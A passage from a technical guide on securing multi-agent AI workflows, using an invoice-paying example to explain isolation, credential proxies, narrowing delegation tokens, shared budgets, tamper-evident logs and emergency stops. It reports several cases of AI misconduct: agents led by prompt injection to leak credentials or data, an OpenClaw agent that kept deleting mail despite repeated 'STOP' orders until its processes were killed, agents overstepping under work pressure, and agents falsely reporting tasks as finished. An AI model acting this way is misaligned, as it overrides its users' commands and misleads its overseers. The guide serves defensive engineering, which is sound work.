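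Containers take more work. OpenClaw's experimental tool Fleet gives each customer or organisation a complete gateway in its own container. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, each container has its own storage, logins and internal network, limits on memory and processor use, and special system privileges removed. The containers can still connect to the internet unless someone adds a firewall rule. Whoever administers the host can read everything in them, including their credentials. OpenClaw recommends a stronger type of container or a small virtual machine for riskier work, and separate machines for hostile customers.

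A virtual machine removes persistent state only if someone resets it. Cursor, which makes the coding agent from the PocketOS incident, gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine. It saves copies of the machine's disk until 90 days pass without use and keeps conversations indefinitely by default, according to Cursor's *Security overview*. Users can delete a conversation on demand but not a saved disk copy.

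Microsoft's Cloud PCs for agents have been generally available since June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says an agent checks out a Windows desktop from a pool, does its task, and returns the desktop for other agents to use. An employee's Cloud PC keeps its contents from day to day, but Microsoft resets an agent's after use, so the next agent shouldn't find the previous one's cookies or memory notes. The reset can't undo what the agent changed elsewhere, such as a mailbox rule that forwards every message to a stranger.

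Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* gives the preview price as $0.40 per hour of use, plus $5 a month for a desktop that is always available. Two hours of invoice work would cost 80 cents at the hourly rate, before any other licences. In *Windows 365 for Agents*, Helm (2026) expects total licensing costs to be hard to predict.

### Keep credentials off the agent's machine

An agent on a separate machine can still leak credentials stored there. Anthropic faced this problem with Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies. In the first design, one container held the software that controlled the model, the code Claude wrote, and the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

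Anthropic moved the controlling software out of the container and put the credentials where code in the container can't reach them. For most outside tools, it works like this:

1. The service stores the customer's OAuth tokens in a vault outside the container.
2. Claude asks a proxy to call a tool. The request carries a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and calls the outside service.
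4. Claude receives the result but never the credential.

For code repositories, the service uses the access token during set-up to copy the repository and configure the connection. The agent can then fetch and send code without handling the token.

Anthropic considered narrower tokens but noted that whoever limits a token has to guess what the model could do with it, and that the guess may become wrong as models improve. That is a good reason to keep the token away from the agent. The token should still be narrow, because a misled agent can ask the proxy to make a harmful call. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's gateway serves as the proxy.

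The agent can also leak information other than credentials. Pluto Security tested Managed Agents and found that credentials from the vault never entered the container, but that the container had unrestricted outgoing internet access by default. A misled agent could therefore send out every invoice it had read. Pluto Security recommends changing the internet access setting first.

This separation made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never used one. Claude can now begin work without a container and start one only when it needs to run something. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

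### When a teammate gives the instructions

Cursor's virtual machines keep its agents apart but don't control who can instruct an agent, as a user's test in 2026 showed. *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes the test, which involved two members of one team. User A asked an agent in the chat service Slack to create a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. User B replied in the same thread and asked the agent to comment on the ticket. The agent added the comment with A's tokens, so it appeared under A's name.

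The user also reported that B could give the agent instructions through its web page if B had the link, and that the agent again acted with A's access. This reportedly worked whatever the team's setting for follow-up messages.

The company replied that this was documented, intended behaviour when the team's follow-up setting is "All", which lets any teammate instruct any agent on the team. It offered two narrower settings. "Disabled" lets only the person who started an agent send it follow-ups. "Service accounts only" lets teammates send follow-ups only to agents started by an account that belongs to the organisation. The company said that using the tokens of whoever wrote the follow-up would require a new feature, and it invited other customers to register their interest.

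The reply didn't address the claim that the web link worked regardless of the setting. An administrator who chooses "Disabled" should test this by opening an agent's link from a colleague's account and trying to send the agent a harmless instruction.

Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* now states that teammates need their own access to an agent's repository before they can send it follow-ups. This protects the code, but not the creator's other logins. The documentation also warns that a teammate with few permissions could gain more by directing an agent that holds someone else's secrets, and it tells administrators to treat the setting that allows follow-ups as carefully as shared keys. Some teams may not know the setting is on, because Blaydator, in *Collaborate with the team on agents*, reported finding it enabled by default.

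Shared follow-ups are useful when a colleague is away and an agent needs a correction. But in this test the agent used A's access for B, which made it a confused deputy. The intersection rule would have prevented this if Jira or a gateway had checked B's rights as well as the agent's.

### Where to put the three agents

The bookkeeper should first end the mail and payment sessions on the shared machine and remove its browser profile. The firm could then arrange the work like this:

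| Part | Where it runs | What it can open | Logins stored there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Its own container, which the firm deletes after each run | This month's invoices, through the gateway | None |
| Coordinator and payment agent | One container | The request and the checked invoice details | None |
| Gateway | A separate virtual machine that no agent can log in to | The grant, supplier list and running total | Mail and payment services |
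| The bookkeeper's browser | The bookkeeper's laptop | Whatever the bookkeeper uses | The bookkeeper's own sessions |
| Signing key for approvals | The bookkeeper's phone | Payment requests awaiting approval | None |

A firewall should let the containers connect only to the gateway and the model's own service. Each tool server should run in the container of the agent that uses it. The new session that writes the summary needs a new container too.

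This is a lot of setup for one monthly task. If the firm can make only one change, it should move the payment login off the agents' machine or leave the payments to the bookkeeper. The three agents could still expose one another's files, but none could use a saved session to pay a stranger. Separate operating-system accounts would be a reasonable next step, since they add no rental cost.

The coordinator and the payment agent can share a container because neither holds a login and both work with the same checked details. Before agents share a trust boundary, the owner should assume that each agent has the combined access of the whole group, and that anyone who can instruct one can instruct the rest. If that would be acceptable, as it often would be for three coding agents working for one developer on the same project, separating them adds little.

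A team can also share an agent if everyone in it is allowed to use all of the agent's access. OpenClaw considers this acceptable for a company team when the agent does only business work, on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and browser profile. Nobody should sign in to a personal account or password manager on that machine. The mail agent should not share a boundary with the payment agent, even though both work for the bookkeeper, because anyone who can email the firm can send text that the mail agent will read.

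## Pass tasks between agents without widening access

The bookkeeper's agents now run separately, but they still have to share work. When the coordinator asks the payment agent to pay the invoices, it also has to pass on some of its access. The gateway holds the real logins, so the agents pass on a token that the gateway accepts for this task.

### Handing over the whole token

The simplest method is to give the payment agent a copy of the coordinator's token, but this gives it more access than it needs. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The payment agent, or anyone who misled it, could then also read the invoices and write to the accountant, although the agent's job is only to pay.

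*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes this as common practice. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. They examined the default behavior of MCP and three frameworks for building agent systems.

| System | How they examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent in place of a language model | Calls outside the agent's task go through |
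| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | No built-in limit on delegated access |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | No built-in limit on delegated access |
| MCP | Read the authorisation specification of July 28, 2026 | A token works at only one server, but nothing narrows it when one agent passes it to another |

None of the three frameworks is presented as an access-control system, and developers can add their own checks. The audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The ratings for MCP are less certain, because they depend on how Dantuluri and Sundi read the specification. Their two tables rate MCP differently on three of eight requirements (key rotation, revocation and audit).

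A2A, the standard through which agents find and call each other, doesn't solve the problem either. Its signed "agent card" establishes who an agent claims to be but, as Wei and Xiong point out, doesn't limit the access another agent passes to it. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a service that issues credentials can't find out through A2A who started a task or which agents have handled it. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can also keep a credential it was supposed to forward and reuse it later.

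To test narrower tokens, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another and checks every call. They invented an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool with a resource, and ran 2,000 random delegations in which an attacker controlled the sub-agent. With a copy of the coordinator's token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

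The first number is the size of the test's invented environment and the second is the size of its invented tasks, so their ratio doesn't predict how much damage a broker would prevent in a real firm. The test didn't use a language model. It does illustrate that the possible damage from a shared token grows with every tool the firm adds, while with narrow tokens it depends only on the task.

The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token still worked if the attacker could present the identity of the program it belonged to.

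### A narrower grant at each step

Attenuation means passing on access that can only be equal to or narrower than one's own. An agent may remove actions from what it passes on and may add conditions, but never the reverse. Wei and Xiong define this using the four parts of a grant that set its limits. A sub-grant γ′ attenuates a grant γ, which they write as γ′ ≤ γ, if all of the following hold:

- ***C*′ ⊆ *C*.** The sub-grant allows no effect that the grant doesn't allow.
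- ***O* ⊆ *O*′.** It keeps every obligation and may add more.
- ***X* ⊆ *X*′.** It keeps every rule about which sources may fill in details and may add more.
- **Δ′ ⇒ Δ.** Whenever its conditions hold, those of the grant hold too. For example, any time before 5 p.m. is also before 6 p.m.

The coordinator could therefore give the payment agent a sub-grant that omits the mailbox and ends an hour early, but it would have to keep the check for whether the firm has already paid an invoice.

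No chain of such steps can exceed the first grant. Call the bookkeeper's grant γ₀ and the later ones γ₁, γ₂ and so on. Each grant attenuates the one before it, so γₙ₊₁ is no wider than γₙ. A subset of a subset is still a subset, and the other three parts of a grant behave the same way, so by induction every later grant is no wider than γ₀. If an enforcement point checks every call against the grant that the agent presents, it will never permit an effect outside the bookkeeper's original list, however long the chain is.

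The argument fails if an agent can reach the service some other way, such as through a browser session that someone left open. The token also has to contain the limits, and the service has to be able to check them. If the token contains only the scope "payments", the service can't distinguish an agent with a $500 limit from one with a $5,000 limit.

A system can check who sent each request and still let agents pass on too much access. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) simulated a healthcare cost claim involving four parties. Their prototype authenticated every request with a signature and tracked requests and authorisations to prevent their reuse. It rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The remaining test, of the delegation path alone, showed that the prototype had no mechanism for narrowing access as agents passed it on.

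### Tokens that the holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, based it on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code, or tag. Anyone who has the key can compute the tag, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the key. With the bookkeeper's gateway, it could work like this:

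1. The gateway chooses a random identifier and computes tag₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier), where *K* is a key that only the gateway knows. It gives the identifier and tag₀ to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator adds the restriction "payments only" and computes tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "payments only"). It gives the payment agent the identifier, the restriction and tag₁, but keeps tag₀.
3. The payment agent can add another restriction in the same way, using tag₁ as the key.
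4. When the gateway receives a request, it recomputes the tags from *K*. It carries out the request only if the last tag matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

The payment agent can't remove "payments only" because it would need tag₀, which it can't recover from tag₁. Adding a looser restriction, such as "up to $5,000", has no effect because the stricter ones still apply. The gateway uses the same method to write the bookkeeper's own limits into the first token. A restriction can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as the bookkeeper's approval of a large payment.

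Macaroons are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder. Also, only the service that holds *K* can check them, which is fine for a firm with one gateway but awkward for a chain that crosses several companies.

Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Any service with the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit token, and the holder can still only narrow the access it grants. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) applies Biscuit to chains of agents. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a trial with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the checks added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Prakash has not yet compared the system with a working OAuth set-up or tested it between organisations in production.

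The cA2A system also adds narrowing tokens to A2A. Wei and Xiong report that its developers measured about 0.22 milliseconds per step when they ran its attenuation checks on 5,400 generated chains in their own environment. At that rate, checking a five-step chain would take about a millisecond, while an agent usually needs seconds to decide what to do, so saving that time is a poor reason to hand over the whole token. It is harder to get services to accept these formats and agree on what the restrictions mean.

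### Tokens that a server narrows

With Token Exchange, the OAuth extension described earlier, an agent asks the authorisation server for a new token at each step instead of narrowing the token itself. The firm can then refuse or record delegations in one place, but agents can't delegate when the server is unreachable. The server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate the standard's support for attenuation as partial. The firm should therefore configure the server to refuse any request for more access than the incoming token allows.

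After the coordinator has delegated to the payment agent, the new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent-01@firm.example",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator-01@firm.example" }
  },
  "scope": "invoices.pay"
}
```

The outer `act` field names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that gave it the task. The standard by Jones and colleagues excludes the inner field from access decisions. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier actors "remain informational only".

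If the firm wants to refuse any payment request that has passed through the mail agent, the authorisation server has to apply that rule before it issues the token, because the payment service can't base the decision on the inner fields. The standard also doesn't require each agent to sign its own step, so anyone who reads the history later has to trust the server that wrote it.

Two drafts submitted to the IETF, neither an adopted standard, propose ways to check the delegation chain. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and validate the path across exchanges that differ in how much of the path they disclose. Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026) proposes that each web request carry the whole chain. The service would check every link and reject the request if any link had widened the scope, loosened a condition or extended the expiry time.

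### A chain for the invoices

The bookkeeper's gateway both issues and checks the tokens, so either method would work. A chain with three steps could look like this:

| Who receives access | What it allows | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, from the bookkeeper | Read this month's invoices, pay listed suppliers up to $500 each and $2,000 in total, and send one summary to the accountant, until 6 p.m. | This is the original grant |
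| Payment agent, from the coordinator | Pay listed suppliers up to $500 each out of the same $2,000, until 5 p.m. | No mail access, an earlier end, and no right to involve other agents |
| Payment tool, from the payment agent | Pay $320 to the stationer for invoice 2101, once, within five minutes | A fixed supplier, amount and invoice, and a single use |

An injected instruction that reaches the payment agent can't make it read the mail, because the agent's token doesn't allow that. If the payment tool is malicious and keeps its token, that token authorizes only one payment, which the firm has already made. To prevent reuse, the gateway has to record which single-use tokens it has accepted, since the tag on a used macaroon is still mathematically valid.

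The chain does create a problem on the shared machine. In the arrangement described earlier, the coordinator and the payment agent share a container because neither holds a login. If the coordinator holds a token that also gives access to the mail, the payment agent may be able to find that token and use it instead of its own narrower one. The firm could move the coordinator to its own container. A better fix would be for the gateway to issue the sub-agents' tokens directly from the bookkeeper's grant, so that the coordinator, which only divides up the work, never holds a token for mail or payments.

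### How far a task may travel

A longer chain has more agents that a malicious document could mislead, and more handoffs where one agent may misstate the task. A grant should therefore limit how many times agents can pass it on. The limit is one in Wei and Xiong's worked example. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Delegation* describes a format in which each token contains a maximum depth and its current depth, which is zero for the original caller. If the coordinator in the invoice chain is at depth zero, the payment agent is at one and the tool at two, so the maximum would have to be two.

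*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes depth one of six ceilings in a "delegation budget". The other five limit the total damage the session could do, the number of irreversible effects, how sensitive the data may be, how far agents may combine access from different domains, and the cost of computing. The system sets the ceilings at the start. Agents can't negotiate them, and the ceilings can only fall as tasks pass down the chain.

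Muruaga also has the system calculate each agent's scope, instead of letting the delegating agent choose it:

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*ᵣₒₗₑ(*pᵢ*)

Here *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) is the delegating agent's scope and *S*ᵣₒₗₑ(*pᵢ*) is what the receiving agent's role allows. The symbol ⊓ means the new scope is whatever the two have in common. If the coordinator may read invoices and make payments, and the payment agent's role covers payments and changes to the supplier list, the payment agent receives only payments. A misled coordinator therefore can't pass its own access to the mail on to the payment agent.

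A depth limit doesn't restrict how many sub-agents an agent can start. With a maximum depth of one, a coordinator could still divide a task among a hundred sub-agents. The grant should also list the agents that may receive work, or at least cap their number.

A limit on delegation depth can't stop an agent from copying a bearer token to another agent, because the depth recorded in the token doesn't change. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, each token belongs to one program, and only that program can use it or delegate from it. Ordinary tokens can get similar protection from DPoP, which requires each request to include a proof signed with the client's private key. But an agent that may not delegate can still use its own token to do what another agent asks. An agent banned from delegating therefore also needs rules about which agents may send it requests.

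### One balance for several agents

If the coordinator starts a second payment agent and also gives it the full $2,000 limit, the two agents can spend $4,000 together. The attenuation rule allows this because it compares each sub-grant with the grant above it and doesn't add up the sub-grants.

The coordinator could instead give each agent $1,000, as long as the gateway deducts each share from what the coordinator can still hand out. This keeps the total within the limit, but one agent may run out of money while the other has some to spare.

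A shared balance avoids this, but the agents can still overspend if each one only checks the balance before paying. Suppose they have spent $1,700 and now want to pay invoices of $280 and $250 at the same moment. Each sees $300 left and makes its payment, which brings the total to $2,230, or $230 over the limit.

The gateway can prevent this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt:

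1. The first agent asks to pay $280. The gateway adds up the money already spent, the money reserved and the new request. The result is $1,980, so it records a reservation for $280 in the same step.
2. The second agent asks to pay $250. The total would be $2,230, so the gateway refuses, and the agent lists the invoice as unpaid.
3. The gateway sends the first payment with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again. The payment service can then recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
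4. If the service confirms the payment, the gateway records the $280 as spent. If the service reports that the payment failed, the gateway releases the reservation.

Wei and Xiong prove that reserving money before each payment keeps spending within the budget. The sum of reserved and spent money starts at zero. A new reservation is allowed only if the sum stays within the budget, a confirmed payment moves money from reserved to spent without changing the sum, and a released reservation reduces it. The sum therefore can't exceed the budget, however many agents there are and whatever order their requests arrive in. The same method works for other shared limits, such as a number of messages or downloads.

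The proof assumes that the gateway eventually receives the outcome of each payment. Suppose the $280 payment gets no reply, and the gateway times out and releases the reserved money. The second agent then pays $250. A minute later the payment service completes the first payment, and the total is again $2,230. The gateway should keep the money reserved until it has checked the outcome with the service.

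*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that limits between a coordinator and its sub-agents don't by themselves prevent overspending when replies get lost, messages repeat or part of the system loses contact. Zhu and Wang instead divide the budget into credits that only one holder can have at a time, like cash, and move these credits along the chain. They tested this by crashing programs and planting errors, including a version that refunded money after a timeout, which their checks caught. For the bookkeeper, one gateway with one database is simpler, and an agent that can't reach the gateway shouldn't pay.

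### Harm that narrower grants don't prevent

An agent can do harm without exceeding its access rights. The payment agent, for example, could pay a forged invoice in a listed supplier's name. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous, or to ask a person to verify it. That could catch some mistakes, but it depends on the model's judgement, so each payment still needs fixed checks.

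Two agents can also do harm by combining rights that are harmless separately. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of collusion between phone apps. One app can read a user's Gmail credentials but can't send them out, so it passes them to an app with internet access. In the invoice example, the mail agent could give the payment agent a confidential sentence from an email, and the payment agent could put it in the reference line of a payment to a supplier. Both agents would be acting within their grants. A single injected instruction that the mail agent passes along could be enough to cause this, even if neither agent has a secret plan.

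Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control to defend against attacks that spread between agents. Under this approach, the system's owner sets rules that the agents can't change. Their system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database and tracks how information moves between them. When the path breaks a rule, SEAgent can block the action or ask the user. The bookkeeper could use such a rule to keep anything from the mailbox out of a payment's reference line, whichever agents it passes through.

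No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the study's tests. The attacks included prompt injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents that misled more privileged ones, but collusion was not a separate category. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The study assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. The second assumption is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressure than under attack. Fixed rules may still stop such mistakes, but the reported success rate doesn't measure that. Someone also has to choose the labels and write the rules correctly.

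A sub-agent can also gain influence through the results it returns. Attenuation limits the access that the coordinator passes down, but not how the coordinator acts on the text it gets back. Suppose a forged invoice leads the mail agent to report that a supplier needs urgent payment and that the bookkeeper has already agreed to a higher limit. The mail agent can't direct payments, but the coordinator can, and it may do so because of the report. It would then be a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of a sub-agent that lacks it.

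Software should therefore check answers as strictly as requests. The checked invoice fields described earlier leave no room for a message about a higher limit. But some answers, such as a sub-agent's summary of a contract, have to be written in prose, and no filter can reliably remove every hidden instruction from them. The coordinator that reads the summary should have as little access as possible, and a person should approve any payment that results from it.

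## Record actions, stop the agent and withdraw access

Checks on each payment won't catch everything, so the bookkeeper also needs a way to see afterwards what the agents did and to stop them while they are working. At Mobile World Congress in March 2026, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called for an end-to-end audit of an agent's work to identify what went wrong and who is responsible. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Crawford was concerned about companies that blame the algorithm and leave nobody answerable.

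### What each record has to answer

A useful record lets a reviewer answer six questions about every action. The table shows the answers the bookkeeper's gateway could record for the $320 payment to the stationer.

| Question | Answer for invoice 2101 | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority did the agent use? | The bookkeeper's | The signed grant |
| Which agent was it, and which version? | Payment agent 01, model version 7, instructions version 4 | The agent's token and the firm's settings for its container |
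| Which grant covered the action? | Grant 31, version 1 | The agent's token |
| Who gave the latest instruction? | The bookkeeper, at 10:01 a.m. | The gateway's list of incoming requests |
| What did the agent do? | It asked to pay $320 to the stationer, and the gateway allowed it | The request and the gateway's decision |
| What was the result? | The payment went through at 10:05 a.m., reference 55064 | The payment service's reply |

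The record needs separate fields for the person whose authority the agent used and the person who instructed it, because these can be different people. In the Cursor case, one teammate's instruction produced a comment under another's name. The gateway should also record the requests it refuses, because a sudden run of refusals may be the first sign that an injected instruction has reached an agent.

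The payment service's own log lacks the information needed to answer most of these questions. If an agent works in the bookkeeper's session, the log shows only the bookkeeper, though a token with an actor field would identify the agent too. The service may also record a network address, but that identifies only the shared machine, which the bookkeeper and all three agents have used.

An account for the agent doesn't solve the problem if other programs use it too. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that runs under an existing account with broad rights. The agent places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators have chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these is enough by itself to explain what happened.

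### Why the gateway should write the record

An agent's report of its own work can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An agent that can run commands may also be able to edit a log on its own machine. The gateway should therefore keep the log, writing one entry before it sends each payment and another when the service replies. If it can't write the first entry, it shouldn't send the payment. It can also store the agent's explanation, marked as the agent's claim, which may help someone understand why the agent made a request.

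The gateway can record only what passes through it. If an agent makes a payment through a browser session that someone left open, the log will have no entry for it. Comparing the log with the bank statement reveals the missing entry.

A task that crosses several services is harder to follow. Wei and Xiong propose that every message between enforcement points carry four items:

- a label for the data
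- a hash of the restrictions that apply
- the version of the grant
- a sequence number

If two neighbouring services hold different hashes, an investigator can tell that a restriction was lost between them. Neither MCP nor A2A has these fields yet.

### Link the entries

Someone who gains access to the log could change an entry to hide a payment. Hashes make such changes visible. For each entry, the gateway computes

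*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where *H* is a function that turns its input into a short code and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. Suppose someone changes $480 to $48 in entry 219. Its code no longer matches the one the gateway stored, and neither does any later code, because each depends on the one before it.

Someone who controls the gateway could recompute all the codes from entry 219 onwards, so the gateway should send its latest code every day to a place it can't alter, such as the accountant's mailbox. The accountant's copy also reveals whether anyone has cut entries from the end of the log. Changes to entries written since the last copy went out could still go unnoticed. The codes don't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. They can't restore an altered entry either, so the firm also needs a backup.

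### Trace a wrong payment

Suppose the stationer calls on December 21 to say that the firm has paid $480 for an invoice of $48.00. The bookkeeper pulls these entries from the log:

| Entry | Time | Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | Nov. 18, 10:03 a.m. | Mail agent, model version 7 | Read message 731 and returned "stationer, 2068, $52" | The gateway accepted the fields |
| 212 | Dec. 18, 8:30 a.m. | The firm's update program | Moved the mail agent to model version 8 | Update complete |
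| 213 | Dec. 18, 10:01 a.m. | Bookkeeper | Issued grant 31 | In force until 6 p.m. |
| 216 | Dec. 18, 10:04 a.m. | Mail agent, model version 8 | Read message 884 and returned "stationer, 2117, $480" | The gateway accepted the fields |
| 219 | Dec. 18, 10:06 a.m. | Payment agent, model version 7 | Asked to pay $480 for invoice 2117 | Allowed: listed supplier, within both limits, not yet paid |
| 220 | Dec. 18, 10:06 a.m. | Gateway | Sent the payment | Completed, reference 55071 |

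It's easiest to read the log backwards. Entry 220 shows that the payment went out, and the log has no second payment for this invoice, so it isn't a duplicate. Entry 219 shows that the payment agent requested the amount it had been given, and that the request passed every check. Entry 216 shows that the amount came from the mail agent. The bookkeeper opens message 884, finds an invoice for $48.00, and concludes that the mail agent put the decimal point one place too far to the right.

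The mail agent's new model may have caused the error. Entry 212 shows that the agent had switched to it that morning, and entry 141 shows that the old model had read a similar invoice from the same supplier correctly. The timing doesn't prove this, but the firm can test it by running message 884 through both versions several times. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper should check every other amount that version 8 has returned and ask the stationer for a credit of $432. The bank's log would have shown only an ordinary payment to a known supplier.

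### Privacy, retention and review

The log is sensitive because it contains suppliers' names and amounts, and because a manager could use it to monitor the bookkeeper. The gateway should record message numbers instead of whole messages, and only the people who review the log should have access to it.

Deleting a linked entry breaks the chain, so the firm can keep personal details in a separate file and put only a hash of them in the log. The gateway should add a random value to the details before hashing them, and store that value with them in the separate file. Otherwise, someone could work out a short detail, such as an amount, by hashing every possible value and comparing the results with the log. When the firm no longer needs the details, it deletes them and the random value, which leaves the chain intact.

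How long to keep the log depends on how late a problem might surface. Payment records belong with the firm's accounts, which tax law may require it to keep for years. The firm can usually be much quicker to delete the record of which messages an agent opened.

The bookkeeper should review refusals and unanswered payments the day they occur. Someone else, such as the accountant, should compare the log with the bank statement each month, because the bookkeeper writes the grants and could miss or hide a mistake in them.

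### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. This was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

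The amendments changed the dates but not the wording of the logging duties. The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) passes over all three articles that contain them:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the text, which specifies particular fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention protection against later changes.
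- **Article 19** covers providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out.
- **Article 26** covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

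The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. Deployers must suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and tell workers before using it in the workplace. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The rules cover systems on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

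An agent that pays suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the firm's position would change if it also let an agent rank applicants. Data protection law already applies to the personal data in the log, whatever the agent does.

### An inbox that Yue couldn't save from a phone

The record helps afterwards, but a runaway agent has to be stopped at once. The mailbox deletion at Meta shows how an attempt to stop one can fail. Summer Yue had asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued to run commands, including one with a note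 to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

Yue later told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise offers no protection, because it is only more text in the conversation, and the software may drop it as it dropped the original instruction.

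The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, which agree with each other, but the extent of the loss is less certain. Crawford said in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshots targeted only mail from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Ahmed reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the instruction on a small test inbox and then relied on it for a much larger one.

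Ending the program worked because it doesn't depend on the model, but Yue had to reach the computer to do it. Cancelling the agent's access at the mail service could also have stopped the deletions, and a user can often do that from a phone. The bookkeeper's emergency stop should likewise be a button on the phone that makes the gateway refuse every further request, even if the agents are still running.

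### Withdraw access in order

Refusing new requests limits the damage, but the agents may still have running programs, valid tokens and jobs waiting to start. A full withdrawal takes five steps:

1. **Close the grant.** The gateway marks grant 31 as withdrawn and raises its version number from 1 to 2. In Wei and Xiong's design, the system then refuses any new reservation of money under version 1.
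2. **Stop the processes.** Whoever runs the machine pauses the agents' containers, along with any programs the agents have started, and turns off any service that restarts them automatically. Pausing is better than deleting because the containers may hold evidence.
3. **Cancel the tokens along the chain.** This includes the tokens of every sub-agent, any refresh tokens and any open browser sessions.
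4. **Block scheduled jobs.** The firm checks the machine's scheduler, the gateway's queue and the services themselves. A mailbox rule that forwards messages, for example, keeps working after the agent has gone.
5. **Settle what has already gone out.** The bookkeeper lists every payment and message that the gateway has sent and finds out what happened to each.

The third step depends on the type of token. Every macaroon in a chain contains the identifier of the first one, so the gateway can block them all by refusing that identifier. Tokens from an exchange have no such link, so the authorisation server needs a list of the tokens it has issued, and services have to check whether a token is still valid. Without the list and the checks, the firm has to wait for the tokens to expire, which takes up to five minutes for the sample token shown earlier.

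Cancelling everything can interrupt other people's work. Suppose the office manager has also given the mail agent a task. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that can cancel a single delegation. The mail agent would lose the access it got from the bookkeeper but keep the access it got independently from the office manager. In an emergency, it's safer to stop the agent completely and restore the office manager's task later, because a misled agent may also misuse the access the office manager gave it.

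### A purchase with an unknown outcome

The last step is the hardest when a service hasn't replied. Zhou and Zhang work through the case of an agent that may buy one item:

1. The agent reserves the one permitted purchase and sends the order under version 1 of the grant, with an identifier.
2. The service doesn't reply in time, so nobody knows whether it has carried out the order.
3. The user withdraws the grant.
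4. The agent tries to send the order again with the same identifier, and the system refuses because the grant is no longer valid.

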